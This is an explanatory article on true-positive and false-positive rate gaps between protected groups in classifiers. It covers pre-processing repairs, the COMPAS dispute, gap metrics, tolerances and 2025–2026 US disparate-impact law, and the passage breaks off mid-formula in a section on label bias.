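# Pre-processing training data to narrow true-positive and false-positive rate gaps between protected groups

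## What true-positive and false-positive rate gaps are

In machine learning, a classifier is a program that sorts cases into two classes, using patterns that a learning algorithm has found in past cases. Banks use classifiers to help decide who gets a loan, employers use them to screen applicants, and some American courts use them to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Every classifier makes mistakes, which can affect one group more than another. For example, a lender's classifier may reject creditworthy women more often than creditworthy men. Researchers measure this unevenness as gaps between groups in two statistics, the true-positive rate and the false-positive rate. Pre-processing methods try to narrow these gaps by changing the data the classifier learns from, without changing the learning algorithm.

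### Labels, scores and the two rates

Training data are a table of records, here one per person. Each record holds features, such as income or length of employment, and a label, which is the outcome the classifier should learn to predict. A lender might give a positive label to a borrower who repaid and a negative label to one who did not. Most classifiers use the features to compute a score between 0 and 1, which is higher when a positive label seems more likely. They then predict positive for everyone whose score reaches a cut-off called the decision threshold. Lowering the threshold makes the classifier predict positive for more people with positive labels, but also for more people with negative ones.

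The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of people with a positive label whom the classifier predicts to be positive. The others with a positive label are false negatives, so the false-negative rate is 1 minus the TPR. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of people with a negative label whom the classifier predicts to be positive. Accuracy is the share of all predictions that match the label.

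A protected group is a set of people who share a characteristic, such as sex, race or age band, that an auditor uses to compare error rates. Its base rate is the share of its members whose recorded label is positive. A TPR gap or an FPR gap is one group's rate minus the other's, so anyone who reports a gap has to state which group's rate they subtracted.

Whether a false positive or a false negative harms the person being classified depends on what the positive label means. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) treats the positive label as the advantaged outcome, such as repaying a loan or winning a promotion. A false negative then denies a loan to someone who would have repaid it. In criminal justice, the positive label usually means a new offence, and a false positive may lead to the detention of someone who would not have reoffended. *AI Fairness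 360* (Bellamy, Dey and colleagues, 2018), a widely used open-source toolkit, has the user declare which label is favourable, which is a sensible first step in any audit.

### A worked example

This example uses an invented dataset of 1,000 people, 600 in group A and 400 in group B, which is small enough to check by hand. A positive label means "qualified".

| Group | Score | People | Positive label | Negative label | Prediction at threshold 0.5 |
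|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 250 | 200 | 50 | positive |
| A | 0.55 | 100 | 55 | 45 | positive |
| A | 0.18 | 250 | 45 | 205 | negative |
| B | 0.80 | 50 | 40 | 10 | positive |
| B | 0.40 | 100 | 40 | 60 | negative |
| B | 0.08 | 250 | 20 | 230 | negative |

The scores are calibrated, meaning that each score equals the share of people with that score who have a positive label. In both A and B, 80% of the people who score 0.80 are qualified. The base rate is 0.50 in A, where 300 of 600 members are qualified, and 0.25 in B, where 100 of 400 are.

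At a decision threshold of 0.5, the classifier accepts 255 of A's 300 qualified people, a TPR of 0.85, and 95 of A's 300 unqualified people, an FPR of 0.317. In B, it accepts 40 of the 100 qualified people, a TPR of 0.40, and 10 of the 300 unqualified people, an FPR of 0.033. Subtracting B's rates from A's gives a TPR gap of 0.45 and an FPR gap of 0.283. A qualified member of B is therefore four times as likely to be rejected as a qualified member of A (0.60 against 0.15).

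Accuracy does not reveal the gaps in TPR and FPR. The classifier is right about 790 of the 1,000 people, or 0.79, and its accuracy is higher for B (0.825) than for A (0.767). This is because B has many unqualified members, and the classifier rejects most of them. A rule that rejected everyone in B would still be right about 75% of the group, with a TPR of zero. The TPR and FPR gaps appear even though every score is correct, because the two groups have different score distributions.

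### Three definitions of equal treatment

Hardt and colleagues proposed two criteria that compare groups within a label. A classifier satisfies equalized odds if its prediction is independent of group once the label is fixed:

P(predicted positive | group A, label *y*) = P(predicted positive | group B, label *y*), for *y* positive and for *y* negative.

The equation requires equal TPRs when *y* is positive and equal FPRs when *y* is negative. Equal opportunity requires only equal TPRs and allows FPRs to differ. The example satisfies neither the equation nor equal opportunity.

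An older criterion, demographic parity, ignores labels and requires the classifier to predict positive for the same share of each group. The example classifier fails this too, accepting 58.3% of A and 12.5% of B. Hardt and colleagues, following earlier work by Cynthia Dwork and others, object to demographic parity on two grounds. First, it can rule out a flawless classifier. In the example, such a classifier would accept exactly the qualified people, half of A and a quarter of B. That satisfies equalized odds, with a TPR of 1 and an FPR of 0 in each group, but violates demographic parity. Second, demographic parity permits careless selection in one group. If the classifier treated A as before and accepted 233 people from B at random, the acceptance shares would match, but only about 58 of those 233 would be qualified.

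Equalized odds also has a weakness, because it assumes the recorded labels are correct. That assumption came into question in the best-known dispute over error-rate gaps.

### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores a criminal defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. In 2016 the American news organisation ProPublica examined how the tool, then sold by the company Northpointe, had performed in Broward County, Florida. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that the reporters obtained the scores of people the county had assessed in 2013 and 2014, matched them to court records, and checked who had a new arrest within two years. They counted a score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending. Their published counts yield these figures.

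| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate (new arrest within two years) | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| Accuracy | 63.8% | 67.0% |
| TPR | 72.0% | 52.3% |
| FPR | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| Flagged people who had a new arrest | 63.0% | 59.1% |

The tool's accuracy differs by about three percentage points between black and white defendants, but its FPR differs by a factor of nearly two. Among defendants with no new arrest, the tool had flagged 805 of 1,795 black people and 349 of 1,488 white people. Among those who did have a new arrest, white defendants were much more likely than black defendants to have received a low score. Moving the cut-off does not remove the pattern. When the reporters counted only scores of 8 and above, black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to receive a false high-risk rating.

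The last row of the table is the positive predictive value, the share of positive predictions that prove right. It is often mistaken for accuracy. Second-hand accuracy figures also vary. *Through the Data Management Lens* (Islam, Fariha and colleagues, 2022) gives 67% for black defendants and 69% for white defendants, which doesn't match the accuracy calculated from ProPublica's own counts.

Northpointe based its defence on that last row. A high score meant roughly the same chance of a new arrest whatever the defendant's race, and the company called the unequal errors a natural consequence of applying an unbiased rule to groups with different score distributions. ProPublica answered that this measure reflects the perspective of a judge, who sees a score and wants to know what it implies. A defendant who will not reoffend cares about the chance of being wrongly labelled high risk, which depended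 heavily on race.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two sides were arguing over quantities that arithmetic ties together. With *p* for the base rate, PPV for the positive predictive value and FNR for the false-negative rate,

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same PPV but different base rates, they cannot have both equal FPRs and equal FNRs. Take a hypothetical tool with a PPV of 0.60 and an FNR of 0.35 in both groups. At Broward County's base rates of 51% and 39%, its FPR has to be 45% for black defendants and 28% for white defendants. The formula shows that Northpointe could not have satisfied everyone by building a better score of the same general kind. It does not settle which equality a court should give up, and Chouldechova says explicitly that fairness is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical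 one.

Both camps also used labels that record new arrests. Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022) point out in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* that these arrests depend on where and whom the police patrol as well as on who offends. A classifier with equal TPRs on such labels may have quite unequal TPRs for actual offending. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, also found that ProPublica had applied a two-year sample cut-off to people without a new arrest but not to people with one. This error raised the overall base rate to 45.1%, where a consistent cut-off gives 36.2%. It barely affects the TPR and FPR, because each is calculated only among people with the same label, so it does not overturn ProPublica's central finding.

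### Changing the data, the training or the predictions

Engineers can narrow a gap at three stages. Pre-processing changes the training data by reweighting or resampling records, or by altering their labels or features. In-processing changes the training itself, for instance by adding a penalty that grows as the groups' error rates diverge. Post-processing adjusts only the trained classifier's output, most simply by giving each group its own decision threshold.

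Most of the research uses in-processing. Hort, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers*, collected 341 publications, of which 212 used in-processing, 123 pre-processing and 56 post-processing, with some using more than one. Pre-processing was therefore more common than post-processing in their count, although Oldfield, Xu and Kandanaarachchi (2025), in *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness*, write that it has had less attention than either alternative.

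People choose to change the data more for practical reasons than theoretical ones. Often the person who wants to fix the problem controls only the data. *Task-tailored Pre-processing* (2026) describes two such cases, an organisation that releases data for others to use and a legacy system whose algorithm nobody can modify. In both, a repaired dataset can replace the original. Oldfield and colleagues also cite simplicity and easier compliance with privacy rules. Privacy is a particular problem for group-specific thresholds, because the operator must know each person's group at every prediction. Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024), in *ABCFair*, consider this often infeasible. Someone who repairs weights or labels needs to know group membership only while preparing the training data.

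Some claims for pre-processing go too far, though. *Task-tailored Pre-processing* claims that repaired data keep later decisions fair whatever the recipient's intent or skill. Defrance and colleagues have the stronger argument: a data provider cannot guarantee this, because whoever trains the classifier may introduce new biases. The recipient also picks the decision threshold. In the worked example, lowering it from 0.5 to 0.4 for everyone cuts the TPR gap from 0.45 to 0.05 without changing any records, and moving it the other way could just as easily undo a repair.

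Pre-processing works with any learning algorithm in the sense that any algorithm will accept the repaired data, but the results can depend on the algorithm. When Islam and colleagues paired each pre-processing method with five kinds of model, the results varied noticeably from one model to the next, whereas post-processing was insensitive to the choice of model. *An Operational Perspective to Fairness Interventions* (2023), written with large software companies in mind, rates pre-processing as more laborious than post-processing because it requires a detailed understanding of the features, while post-processing doesn't require knowledge of the model's internals. An auditor without access to the training data cannot use pre-processing at all.

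Another problem is that none of the four pre-processing methods in Defrance and colleagues' benchmark targets the TPR or FPR. Two target demographic parity, and the other two have no fairness criterion that the user can set. Whether such methods narrow error-rate gaps therefore has to be tested experimentally.

### The public datasets

Those experiments draw on a small stock of public data. Fabris and colleagues went through fairness research from 2014 to mid-2021 and found Adult in 118 articles, COMPAS in 81 and German Credit in 35, with Bank Marketing and Default of Credit Card Clients further down the list. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025) has the same three at the top, and *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) still names them as the usual choice. Le Quy, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine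 learning*, describe all five:

- Adult holds 48,842 records from a 1994 US census survey, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, with sex, race or age defining the groups.
- COMPAS is ProPublica's file of 7,214 Broward County defendants, from which researchers predict a new arrest within two years and compare groups mostly by race.
- German Credit covers 1,000 borrowers at a German bank in 1973–1975, each a good or a bad credit risk, and researchers compare them by sex or age.
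- Bank Marketing has 45,211 records from a Portuguese bank's campaigns between 2008 and 2013, with a positive label for clients who took out a term deposit and groups by age or marital status.
- Default of Credit Card Clients follows 30,000 customers in Taiwan in 2005 and asks who will default the next month, with groups by sex, education or marital status.

In COMPAS and the Taiwanese data, the positive label is the unwelcome one, so a high FPR harms the people wrongly predicted positive. In the other three datasets, a positive prediction is usually better for the person.

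These datasets are familiar but flawed. Fabris and colleagues note that Adult's $50,000 line is arbitrary and that moving it changes both accuracy and fairness results. German Credit has a worse defect, because it stores sex and marital status in one variable. One code covers both single men and women who are married, separated or divorced, so nobody can recover a borrower's sex. Many researchers have split the variable by sex anyway. Le Quy and colleagues did so and counted 690 men and 310 women, with a higher share of bad risks among the women. Because the real make-up of these two groups is unknown, a gap measured between them can't be read as a gap between men and women.

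## Measuring the gaps and setting a tolerance

Two auditors can take the same predictions and report different gaps, because several formulas are in common use. With B's rate always subtracted from A's, they are:

TPR gap = TPR(A) − TPR(B)

FPR gap = FPR(A) − FPR(B)

Signed average odds difference = (TPR gap + FPR gap) / 2

Absolute average odds difference = (|TPR gap| + |FPR gap|) / 2

Larger gap = whichever of |TPR gap| and |FPR gap| is greater

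In the worked example, the gaps are 0.45 and 0.283, so the signed and absolute averages are both 0.367 and the larger gap is 0.45. The two averages are equal because A has the higher rate both times, but they differ when the gaps have opposite signs. Suppose the TPR is 0.80 in A and 0.70 in B, while the FPR is 0.20 in A and 0.30 in B. The TPR gap is +0.10 and the FPR gap is −0.10, so the signed average is zero. Yet the classifier rejects a larger share of qualified people in B than in A and accepts a larger share of unqualified people, so it is worse at distinguishing the two in B. The absolute average and the larger gap are both 0.10.

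Yu, Chakraborty and Menzies (2021), in *FairBalance*, point out that a zero signed average of the TPR and FPR gaps means only that the two rates add up to the same sum in both groups. They use this average to check whether a classifier favours one group overall, and pair it with the TPR gap. If both are zero, the FPR gap must be zero too. Averaging the absolute gaps can still hide a large one, because gaps of 0.18 and 0.02 average 0.10. An auditor who wants a single number does better with the larger of the two absolute gaps, since a limit on it holds for both rates.

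For more than two groups, Yu and colleagues measure the TPR gap as the highest group TPR minus the lowest. Their version of the average odds difference adds each group's TPR to its FPR, subtracts the lowest sum from the highest and halves the result, so opposite gaps in TPR and FPR still cancel. Computing the TPR and FPR ranges separately avoids this.

Groups can also be defined by combinations of characteristics, such as black women or white men, which can reveal gaps that don't appear when each characteristic is measured separately. Suppose there are 100 qualified applicants in each of four groups, and the TPR is 0.80 for white men and black women but 0.60 for black men and white women. The TPR is then 0.70 for men, women, black applicants and white applicants, so there is no gap by sex or race alone, but the range across the four groups is 0.20.

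### Average scores and decision thresholds

All these formulas use yes-or-no predictions, so their results depend on the decision threshold. Researchers sometimes compare average scores instead. Yu and colleagues do this to analyse how weights on training records affect equalized odds. They replace the TPR with the average score of people with a positive label, and the FPR with the average score of people with a negative label. In the worked example, the average score of qualified people is 0.661 in A and 0.496 in B, a gap of 0.165, compared with a TPR gap of 0.45 at a threshold of 0.5.

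Sweeping the threshold, which means recomputing the gaps at every cut-off that changes a prediction, explains the difference.

| Decision threshold | TPR in A | TPR in B | TPR gap | FPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| above 0.55, up to 0.80 | 0.667 | 0.40 | 0.267 | 0.133 |
| above 0.40, up to 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.283 |
| above 0.18, up to 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.083 |
| above 0.08, up to 0.18 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.767 |

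Above 0.80 the classifier rejects everyone, and at 0.08 or below it accepts everyone, so both gaps are zero. The gap in average scores is the mean of the TPR gap over all thresholds from 0 to 1. Multiplying each TPR gap in the table by the width of its threshold range and summing the results gives 0.165 again. But a lender uses one threshold at a time, and most of the others don't affect its applicants. Gaps of opposite sign at different thresholds can cancel in the average, so a repair can bring the gap in average scores within tolerance while the TPR gap at the lender's threshold stays outside it.

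Operators should therefore report both the gap at the operating threshold and the largest gap in the range where they might move it. A lender that shifts its cut-off between 0.35 and 0.50 as funds allow should report 0.45 here, even if the cut-off is 0.35 on the day of the audit.

### How much of a gap could be chance

A gap measured on held-out data is an estimate, and small groups make it a rough one. Suppose a classifier has a TPR of 0.80 on 200 people with a positive label in one group and 0.70 on 50 in another. The standard error of the gap is

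√(0.80 × 0.20 / 200 + 0.70 × 0.30 / 50) = 0.071.

Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 0.14. The measured gap is 0.10, but the data are compatible with gaps from −0.04 to 0.24. The smaller group causes most of this uncertainty. Adding people to the larger group could not bring the margin below 0.13, whereas adding 150 qualified people to the smaller group would cut it to 0.08. The sample size for each rate is the number of people in the group with the relevant label, so a group of 1,000 with a base rate of 5% supplies only 50 people for estimating a TPR.

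Chance inflates, on average, any measure that subtracts the lowest group rate from the highest. If every group has a true TPR of 0.75 and 50 people with a positive label, the expected range is about 0.07 across two groups, 0.13 across four and 0.17 across eight. An auditor who splits the data by sex, race and age band can therefore find a gap that looks serious even if the true TPR is the same for every group.

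No simple formula gives the margin for a range or for the larger of two gaps, so auditors usually use the bootstrap. They draw a new sample of the same size from the held-out records, with replacement, and recompute the gap. They repeat this a few thousand times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Drawing separately within each group-label cell keeps the cell counts fixed. For the plain TPR gap above, the bootstrap gives nearly the same interval as the formula. An absolute gap or a range can't be negative, so its bootstrap interval will almost never include zero, and excluding zero is therefore not evidence that a gap exists. The bootstrap also treats the classifier as fixed, so the interval leaves out the variation from retraining it on different data.

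*Achieving Equalized Odds by Resampling Sensitive Attributes* (Romano et al., 2020) presents a formal test of whether a classifier violates equalized odds. The test assigns each person an artificial group, drawn using only that person's label. Equalized odds holds for these artificial groups by construction, so repeating the draw many times shows how large a violation can arise by chance alone. With two groups and a yes-or-no label, a simple version shuffles group membership among people who share a label. In the example with 200 and 50 people, about 18% of shuffles produce a TPR gap of at least 0.10 in either direction, so the observed gap is weak evidence of a real one.

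A test of this kind has limited use in an audit because it will detect a gap too small to matter if there is enough data and miss a large one if there is too little. An interval gives the plausible sizes of the gap, which an auditor can compare with a tolerance.

Another approach is to run t-tests across the folds of a cross-validation. Cross-validation splits the data into parts, called folds, and tests a model on each fold after training it on the others. Joshi (2025), in *Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms*, used 250 folds of US data on released prisoners and treated the 250 results for each race as a sample. For one of the four models, the share of people predicted not to reoffend was 0.064 higher among white people than among black people, with a t-statistic of 112.

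That t-statistic is not credible. The paper puts the dataset at 250,000 people, but its tables add up to 25,750. With 25,750 people, the standard error of such a difference is about 0.006, while a t-statistic of 112 implies 0.0006. If the t-statistics were divided by ten, the larger gaps would still be significant, but some smaller ones would not, including an FPR gap of 0.001 that Joshi reports as significant bias against white people.

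Folds are a poor unit for a t-test even when the arithmetic is right. Any two of the 250 models share 248 of their 249 training folds, so their results are not independent. Repeating the procedure with new splits also increases the t-statistic, because it produces more results without adding people. It is safer to collect each person's one held-out prediction, compute the gap once from all those predictions, and bootstrap over people.

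### Where 0.05, 0.1 and four-fifths come from

Auditors often call a classifier fair if its gaps stay below 0.05 or 0.1. Neither number follows from the definition of a gap or from any statistical theory. The 0.1 threshold comes largely from software, since the web demonstration of the AI Fairness 360 toolkit treats an average odds difference between −0.1 and 0.1 as fair. The 0.05 threshold matches the usual significance level in statistics, which is the probability of a false alarm and is unrelated to the size of a gap. *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (Jiang and Dobriban, 2025) leaves the tolerance to the user, who sets a separate number for each criterion.

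The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four US federal agencies adopted in 1978. The agencies generally see evidence of adverse impact when an employer selects one race, sex or ethnic group at less than four-fifths of the rate of the group with the highest rate. The employer then has to show that the procedure is valid for the job. The ratio was always a rule of thumb. A smaller difference can still count as adverse impact if it is significant, and a larger one may not if the numbers are small.

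The Guidelines lost much of their official backing in 2025 and 2026. An executive order of April 2025 aimed to end, as far as possible, the use of disparate-impact liability, which makes an organisation liable for practices that disproportionately harm a protected group, even if it meant no harm. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel issued *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), which calls the Guidelines unconstitutional because they base liability on effects alone. Title VII is the main US law against job discrimination. The opinion also holds that an employer who adopts even a race-neutral measure to change the racial balance is discriminating intentionally. On that view, an American employer who repairs training data to narrow a racial gap in hiring takes a legal risk.

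The opinion did not repeal anything. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) advises employers that the opinion lacks the force of law and that they can still be liable. A lawyer quoted in SHRM's *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* makes the same point about private lawsuits. The federal personnel office dropped the Guidelines from its own hiring rules on 31 July, but NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations* says this has limited practical effect on private employers.

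The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, has gone further and by October had sent a proposal to rescind the Guidelines to the White House for review, as Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported. Its agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, effective January 2027. But the National Law Review noted that the agency had not yet issued one and that other agencies could keep applying the Guidelines.

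### Why a rule about selection rates does not carry over

Even at full legal strength, the four-fifths rule would be the wrong test for TPR and FPR gaps. It compares selection rates, meaning the share of each group predicted positive, and these depend on the base rate as well as on the classifier's errors:

selection rate = base rate × TPR + (1 − base rate) × FPR.

*Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) uses the example of a hypothetical bank that screens mortgage applications from 6,000 experienced workers, a third of whom would repay on time, and 2,000 young workers, 10% of whom would. The table compares three possible classifiers, with the ratio of selection rates added.

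| Classifier | TPR, experienced / young | FPR, experienced / young | Selected, experienced / young | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 / 0.70 | 0.30 / 0.30 | 43% / 34% | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.70 / 0.70 | 0.10 / 0.26 | 30% / 30% | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.30 / 0.30 | 0.30 / 0.30 | 30% / 30% | 1.00 |

Classifier 1 satisfies equalized odds exactly but fails the four-fifths rule. Classifier 2 passes the rule with a selection-rate ratio of 1, but young applicants who would not repay are 2.5 times as likely to be selected as experienced applicants who would not repay. Classifier 3 has no gaps of any kind, but it selects 30% of the people who would repay and 30% of those who would not, which is no better than selecting at random.

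The four-fifths ratio is also a poor test when applied to TPRs and FPRs. TPRs of 0.95 and 0.78 have a ratio of 0.82, which passes. But the matching false-negative rates are 0.05 and 0.22, so qualified people in the second group are more than four times as likely to be rejected. FPRs of 0.01 and 0.02 have a ratio of 0.5, which fails, though the difference is only one extra false positive per hundred unqualified people.

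### Which criteria conflict

The mortgage example illustrates a general result. If two groups have the same TPR and the same FPR, the formula for the selection rate implies

selection-rate gap = (base rate of A − base rate of B) × (TPR − FPR).

When base rates differ, this is zero only if TPR equals FPR, as in classifier 3. Bargh and colleagues conclude that demographic parity and equalized odds can both hold only if base rates are equal or the classifier is random. Equal opportunity is easier to combine with demographic parity because it lets the FPR differ between groups, as in classifier 2.

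*The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) proves that when base rates differ, any two of demographic parity, equalized odds and calibration conflict if each must hold for the scores as a whole. Scores that satisfy demographic parity and equalized odds carry no information about the label, scores that satisfy equalized odds and calibration must be perfect, and no scores satisfy both demographic parity and calibration.

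These results are less restrictive than they sound, because they concern equal rates at every threshold, while most audits check only one. Take two groups with the sizes and base rates of the worked example. In A, 300 people score 0.80, of whom 240 are qualified, and the other 300 score 0.20, of whom 60 are qualified. In B, 140 people score 0.571, of whom 80 are qualified, and the other 260 score 0.077, of whom 20 are qualified. The scores are calibrated, and at a threshold of 0.5 both groups have a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.20, so calibrated scores can produce zero gaps at a single threshold. However, 80% of positive predictions are correct in A and 57% in B, a difference that follows from Chouldechova's formula. The average scores of qualified people also differ, by 0.21. An older theorem by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan shows that when base rates differ, calibrated scores can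 have equal averages within each label only if they are perfect.

Matsui Smola and Smola also give a lower bound for classifiers that come close to both criteria without meeting them. For a yes-or-no decision, the selection-rate gap plus the larger of the TPR and FPR gaps is at least

|base rate of A − base rate of B| × |TPR − FPR|,

with the TPR and FPR taken from either group. An auditor can use this to judge an organisation's claim that unequal base rates made its gaps unavoidable. In the worked example, the selection-rate gap is 0.458 and the larger error-rate gap is 0.45, which makes 0.908. The bound is 0.133. At a threshold of 0.4 the total falls to 0.292, against a bound of 0.142. Base rates therefore account for only a small part of the original gaps. Methods built to improve fairness also tend to fall short of what the bound allows. Matsui Smola and Smola tested three ways of removing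 group information from features on Adult, COMPAS and Californian income data, and most versions were well short of the best achievable balance.

The title of their paper refers to a broader theorem. If two groups' data differ at all, a classifier that satisfies any finite list of criteria will violate some other criterion. Small TPR and FPR gaps at one threshold are worth having, but they don't prove that a classifier is fair in general.

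### Choosing a tolerance

No standard tolerance has a good claim to be the right one, so it makes sense to start from the people affected. Multiplying a gap by the number of people with the relevant label turns it into a count. In ProPublica's data, COMPAS wrongly flagged 805 black defendants, but would have wrongly flagged 421 at the FPR of white defendants. The FPR gap of 0.21 therefore amounts to 384 additional black defendants wrongly flagged, and a tolerance of 0.05 would still have allowed about 90.

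The same calculation works in reverse, from an acceptable number of errors to a tolerance. Suppose a lender expects 10,000 applicants from group B next year, 2,500 of them qualified. Each 0.01 of TPR gap then means the lender rejects 25 more qualified people from B than it would at A's rate. If it decides that it can justify no more than 50 of these extra rejections, its TPR tolerance is 0.02. The FPR needs its own tolerance because false positives cause a different harm. A wrongly approved borrower, for instance, may default and end up in debt. The person responsible should set both tolerances before seeing the results, because someone who has seen the gaps will tend to choose tolerances just above them.

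The held-out data must also be large enough to check the tolerance. A classifier clearly passes only if the whole confidence interval for the gap lies within the tolerance on both sides of zero. If both groups have a TPR of about 0.75 and the same number of qualified people, a 95% margin of 0.10 requires about 145 qualified people per group, a margin of 0.05 about 580, and a margin of 0.02 about 3,600. These are minimums, because a margin as wide as the tolerance is enough only when the observed gap is zero. If the observed gap is 0.02 and the tolerance is 0.05, the margin can be at most 0.03, which requires about 1,600 qualified people per group.

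To check a tolerance of 0.02, the lender in this example would need held-out records of at least 14,400 people from group B, which is more than a year's applicants. It could combine several years of data or report that the result is undecided. Raising the tolerance to whatever the data can confirm would be a mistake, because the harm to each rejected applicant does not depend on the size of the test set.

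A result is inconclusive when its interval lies partly inside the tolerance and partly outside. The gap of 0.10 measured on 200 and 50 people has an interval from −0.04 to 0.24, so it neither passes nor fails a tolerance of 0.10. In the worked example, by contrast, if the 1,000 people were held-out data, the TPR gap would be 0.45 with a margin of 0.10, and the classifier would fail any tolerance a lender could reasonably defend.

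## Finding the cause of a gap and checking the labels

The cause of a gap outside the tolerance should be found before the data is changed, because a change that removes one cause can leave another untouched or make it worse. Common causes are different base rates under one decision threshold, features that predict less well for one group, too few records from a group, selective collection and label bias. Label bias, where the recorded labels are wrong more often or in a different direction for one group, is the hardest to detect because it also distorts the measured gap.

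### Different base rates under one threshold

The worked example has a TPR gap of 0.45, even though its scores are correct, because 350 of group A's 600 members score above the threshold, compared with 50 of group B's 400. B's scores are lower because its base rate is lower, and 40 of its 100 qualified members are rejected with a score of 0.40, just below the threshold.

Ordinary training produces such gaps by default, as Yu and colleagues show for logistic regression, a standard method that turns a weighted sum of features into a score. They assume that the average score in each group matches the group's base rate, *p*. Let *c₁* be the average score of the group's qualified members and *c₀* that of its unqualified members. Then

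*p* × *c₁* + (1 − *p*) × *c₀* = *p*, so *p*/(1 − *p*) = *c₀*/(1 − *c₁*).

Unless the scores are perfect, groups with different base rates must differ in at least one of the averages *c₁* and *c₀*. On eight public datasets, larger differences in base rates generally went with larger gaps.

To see how much of a gap comes from base rates, an auditor can confirm that the scores are calibrated in each group, then recompute B's scores as if B had A's base rate. The odds of being qualified are 1 to 1 in A and 1 to 3 in B, so the auditor triples the odds behind each of B's scores. The scores of 0.80, 0.40 and 0.08 become 0.92, 0.67 and 0.21. At a threshold of 0.5, B's TPR is then 0.80 and its FPR is 0.233, which leaves a TPR gap of 0.05 and an FPR gap of 0.083. Base rates and the position of the threshold therefore account for 0.40 of the original TPR gap of 0.45. The adjusted scores are useful only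 for diagnosis because they overstate the chance that a member of B is qualified.

### Features that predict less well for one group

A lender may know a lot about applicants with long credit histories and little about recent immigrants. Its scores will then separate good borrowers from bad ones less well among immigrants, and moving the threshold can't fix that. The usual measure of separation is the AUC, the chance that a random person with a positive label scores higher than a random person with a negative one, counting ties as half. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) suggests computing it separately for each group. In the worked example, the AUC is 0.80 in A and 0.82 in B, so weak features are not the cause of B's low TPR.

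Features can also be wrong in one group, for example if a test understates the ability of people who took it in a second language. A similar AUC in both groups does not rule this out, because subtracting the same amount from everyone's score in that group preserves their order. Checking for this error requires a second measure of the same trait, such as later job performance.

### Too few records from a group

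Ceccon and colleagues tested whether gaps come from a shortage of training records from the smaller group, as people often assume. They deleted part or all of the disadvantaged group from the training data while keeping it in the test data. In six of eight comparisons across seven datasets, even complete removal did not significantly widen the gap, and in Adult by marital status the gap fell from 0.36 to 0.29. Removing 80% of the women from Adult moved the TPR gap between men and women only from 0.08 to 0.09, though removing all of them raised it to 0.21.

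This is probably because what a classifier learns from one group in these datasets mostly carries over to the other, though it may not where the features relate to the label differently in each group. An auditor can check this by retraining with half and then a quarter of the smaller group's records. If the gap hardly changes, more records of the same kind probably won't help, though more held-out records would still make the measurement more precise.

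### Selective collection

A group can have plenty of records that still misrepresent it. *How to be fair?* (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax administration falsely accused thousands of parents of fraud. The data behind its risk model relied heavily on tips from citizens. Favier and colleagues consider it plausible that citizens were quicker to report foreigners than Dutch people for the same conduct. If so, the data contained too many cases of fraud by foreigners.

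When the chance of entering the data depends only on group and label, the effect is simple. The odds of a positive label in the data equal the true odds multiplied by

chance that a positive record enters / chance that a negative record enters.

If qualified members of B were half as likely to enter the data as unqualified ones, B's odds of being qualified would fall from 1:3 to 1:6 in the data, and its base rate from 0.25 to 0.14. The measured TPR and FPR of a given classifier would still be correct on average, because each rate is calculated among people with the same label. But a classifier trained on these data would learn scores that are too low for B.

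Selection that depends on the score distorts the measured gap more. A lender learns whether applicants repay only if it accepts them, a problem known as selective labels. If the lender in the worked example audited its classifier on accepted applicants alone, it would find a TPR of 1 and an FPR of 1 in both groups, and so no gap. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) considers filling in the missing labels with a predictive model, but that model's errors distort the measured disparity. Accepting a small random sample of applicants below the threshold gives better evidence, but the lender will make some bad loans.

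To detect selective collection, an auditor can compare the number of records for each combination of group and label with a count from an outside source, and count missing labels by group and score.

### Why label bias is different

TPR and FPR depend on the recorded labels, so wrong labels distort both rates. More held-out data will not help if its labels come from the same source.

COMPAS, for example, uses arrests as labels. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, note that arrest rates for some offences differ greatly between groups that offend at similar rates. An offender who isn't arrested gets a negative label, so correctly rating him as high risk counts as a false positive.

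Health spending is a similarly flawed stand-in for illness. Favier and colleagues recount a 2019 study in which Obermeyer and colleagues examined an algorithm widely used in US health care. Black patients were sicker on average than white patients assigned the same risk level by the algorithm. The algorithm predicted costs, and the health system had historically spent less on black patients than on white patients with the same needs. A classifier that predicted high spending perfectly would have a TPR of 1 and an FPR of 0 in both groups but would still miss sick black patients.

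Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, give a formula for the distortion. If label errors are random among people with the same group and true label,

measured TPR = *s* × true TPR + (1 − *s*) × true FPR,

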